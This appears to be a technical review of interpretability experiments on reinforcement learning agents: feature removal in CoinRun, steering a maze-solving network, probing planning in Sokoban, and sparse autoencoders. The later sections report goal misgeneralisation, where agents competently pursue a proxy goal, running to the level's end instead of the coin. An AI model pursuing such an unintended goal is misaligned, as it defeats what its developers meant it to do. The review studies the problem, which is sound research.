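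The last row shows that the agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Removing the feature raised the rate of buzzsaw failures by about 12 percentage points, while hiding the buzzsaws themselves raised it by about 32, so by this measure the edit made the agent roughly 39% blind to buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered.

Backup routes like these also make negative results hard to interpret. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(u_1, u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ both detect buzzsaws. Removing only one would change nothing, so a researcher who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that the agent uses neither.

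Removing too much is also uninformative. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies Pong agents that have between 1 and 64 active units in one hidden layer. Removing all the active units reduced every agent's score to −21, the worst possible result. But if the remaining units are inert, as the paper concludes, the later layers then receive no information about the screen, and any agent would lose. The experiment confirms that the information passes through the active units but doesn't show what any of them represents.

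### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) both removed and inserted features in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Their network had learned to reach cheese in randomly generated mazes, where the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

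A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. The researchers looked at the activations and found 11 channels that were active near the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the most probable action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

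A control with 11 randomly chosen channels gives more mixed results. The table shows the change in action probabilities, averaged over all open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese channels. However, replacing those channels still had 70% as much effect when the cheese was in the same place as when it was in a different place, so they must also carry other information that affects the policy. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts.

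They then steered the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. Setting one point in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the target $s_t$:

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average per-step probability over all target squares was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. These figures are not success rates. If every step has a probability of 0.647, the chance of following a ten-step path without a detour is $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3%. More usefully, the edits raised the path probability at every distance from the route to the top right corner, although squares far from that route remained hard to reach.

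Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. As with the invisible buzzsaws, changing the game had a larger effect than changing the known features, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues also subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek the cheese more, so a direction can affect a behaviour when subtracted without strengthening it when added.

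### Changing a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) tested a more ambitious claim, that an agent had learned to plan. The agent played a version of Sokoban in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each of the three layers in its recurrent network had an 8×8 memory matching the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The agent had no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

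The researchers trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square from its 32 numbers: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". These facts concern the agent's future behaviour, so the current board doesn't show them directly. The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the raw observation, and the arrows they predicted usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

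To test whether the agent uses these apparent plans, the researchers added the probe's weight vector $w_k$ for an answer $k$ to the memory at a square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They designed levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally chooses the short one. They added the vector for "never" on the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. They used random vectors of similar length as a control. Each figure is an average over five probes or five random vectors, on 200 levels.

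| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, but their results varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation was 37.9 points around a mean of 27.8%, which is only possible if at least one of the five random vectors worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. A likely reason for their success is that the researchers chose which squares to disturb. Almost any disturbance that diverts the agent from the short route will send it the long way, whatever the vector represents. The strongest evidence therefore comes from the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

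The results on a second set of 200 levels are even more persuasive. In these levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent failed every level when it had to move at once, but solved most of them when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box aside, also let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. The result depended on the layer, though. In layer 2, the vectors for the box alone were no better than random ones.

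These experiments show that the agent's memory represents its future moves and that these representations influence what it does. The evidence that the agent also searches through alternatives is weaker, because much of it consists of pictures in which routes grow or change from one step to the next. The best evidence for search is that the agent needed more waiting time in levels with longer corridors, as we would expect if it worked backwards from the far end.

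### Activations outside their normal range

A common objection to all these experiments is that the edited activations may be unlike anything the network produces during play. An edit that makes the agent fail may have broken the network instead of removing one piece of information, and an edit that steers the agent may work through a normally inactive pathway. For example, a unit might be zero in every recorded frame but have a large weight on the action "left". Setting it to 5 would make the agent go left, although the unit plays no part in the agent's ordinary behaviour.

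Bush and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they varied the strength of their edits. Weak edits had little effect, but strong ones also succeeded less often, which they attribute to activations moving too far from their usual distribution. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths would therefore be suspect. Mini and colleagues chose their value of +5.5 by trying a range of strengths on one maze, so it would help to compare it with the largest values that channel 55 reaches naturally.

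There are several ways to answer the objection:

- **Check that other abilities survive.** A broken CoinRun agent should fail in every way, but the one blinded to buzzsaws avoided enemies as well as before. Its edit was also mild, since a channel that detects buzzsaws should be near zero in most frames anyway.
- **Compare with random changes of the same size.** Bush and colleagues did this, and their results show that the control matters.
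- **Look for improvements.** A damaged network might well choose a worse route, but damage is an unlikely explanation when an agent starts to solve puzzles it had always failed.
- **Copy activations from a real observation.** Each copied value is then one that the network actually produces. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses this method, called activation patching, on the chess program Leela by copying activations between a position and an altered version of it.

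Copying doesn't remove the problem completely. When Mini and colleagues transferred 11 channels from one maze to another, the other 117 still described the second maze, and it's possible that no real maze produces that combination. One could measure how unusual such a mixture is by comparing its distance from the nearest recorded activation vector with the usual distances between recorded vectors, though the published experiments don't include this check.

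Changing the game instead of the network avoids artificial activations, but a new scene can also produce unfamiliar ones. For example, an agent that has never seen a coin in the middle of a level may represent it unusually. The evidence is most convincing when both kinds of intervention support the same conclusion, as they did for buzzsaws.

### Sparse autoencoders

Hilton and colleagues were fortunate that a single channel roughly matched each object. When a network spreads a quantity over several units, there is no obvious direction to remove. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives a robot's gripper action as an example. Sparse autoencoders are meant to supply better candidates for removal by rebuilding a layer's activations from a longer list of mostly inactive features.

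A common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(z, K) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to the original activation vector $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and a researcher can add or remove it exactly as in the experiments above.

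Some researchers have tested sparse autoencoders on networks whose contents they could check. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used models of chess and Othello because linear probes could already recover many facts about the board from the layer being studied. These models stood in for language models and were not reinforcement learning agents.

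Much of the work from 2026 studies robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Developers often train these policies by imitation, so the results may not apply to agents that learn from reward. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on 500 attempts at robot tasks, allowing 64 to be active at a time, and looked for features associated with success or failure. Even if no feature were related to the outcome, testing each one at the usual 5% level would produce about 100 false positives.

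The choice of labels also matters. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) scores features against events in the robot's behaviour that a separate procedure extracts from the recordings. This is safer than naming a feature after looking at its strongest examples, because the events do not depend on the autoencoder.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* studies an agent that sorts shapes into buckets. Its labels are concepts such as the selected shape and the selected bucket, and its test measures how many of the relevant decisions a set of features covers when each feature has to be precise. But the researchers also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores from the sparse code, so features that follow the chosen bucket are partly a product of that training.

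All these scores measure association, so researchers still need to intervene on a feature that passes to test whether the agent uses it. The autoencoder also needs an intervention test, because $\hat h$ never matches $h$ perfectly and the missing part might matter to the agent. Researchers can let the agent act on $\hat h$ instead of $h$ and check whether its return falls, similar to how Rupprecht and colleagues had an agent play from reconstructed frames.

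### A coin detector in an agent that ignores coins

Knowing that an agent uses a feature may not reveal the agent's goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and then placed the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward.

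This bears on the work of Hilton and colleagues, who had found a coin feature that contributed positively to the value. The same team ran their published network on levels with a moved coin, and it too ignored the coin, reaching it only by accident. An agent can therefore have a coin detector with positive attribution without seeking coins. On the training levels, a coin meant the end was near, which is enough to explain why it raised the value.

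An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by chance, so its collection rate alone doesn't show whether it seeks the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect greater skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate the rate of accidental collection. Their agents did slightly better than this baseline, so they may not have been completely indifferent to the coin.

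### How value and policy come apart

An actor-critic network can use the coin to estimate value but ignore it when choosing actions. Suppose the coin shifts the last hidden layer by a vector $d$. The value then changes by $w_V \cdot d$ and the score of each action $a$ by $w_a \cdot d$, where $w_V$ and $w_a$ are the output weights for the value and the action. If $w_a \cdot d$ is the same for every action, the softmax gives the same probabilities as before, however much the value changes. The network of Hilton and colleagues has 512 units in this layer and nine actions. Its policy depends only on eight independent differences between action scores, so the layer can change along at least 504 independent directions without affecting the policy.

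Training doesn't force the two outputs to agree either. The critic learns to predict reward, and it can use the coin or the wall behind it as a cue. The actor learns which actions turned out better than the critic predicted, and on the training levels, heading right always led to the coin. The agent doesn't use the critic during play.

Langosco and colleagues found such a disagreement in their own network. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference, which suggests that the critic had learned to value the end wall. They then made that wall permeable. An agent that also valued the wall would have stopped there, but theirs passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall,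 so a picture of the estimates would have given the wrong idea of where the agent was heading.

### Which goal an agent learns

More varied training can correct the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still found misgeneralisation in agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds. Methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return were more robust.

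When several goals are consistent with an agent's training, it is hard to predict which one it will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually had more influence than colour in a different maze. They trained 108 agents in one or two stages to reach objects with a particular shape and colour, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second.

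The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. An agent can therefore have stable preferences that its current training task doesn't reveal.

Moving the coin and editing the network test different things, and the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained with different shares of randomly placed coins would be well suited to combining the two methods. A researcher could remove the coin feature from each agent and then test the agent on levels with a moved coin. If the edit made the agents trained with random coins collect fewer coins but hardly changed those trained only with coins at the end of the level, the feature would have a role in seeking coins in the first group but not in the second.
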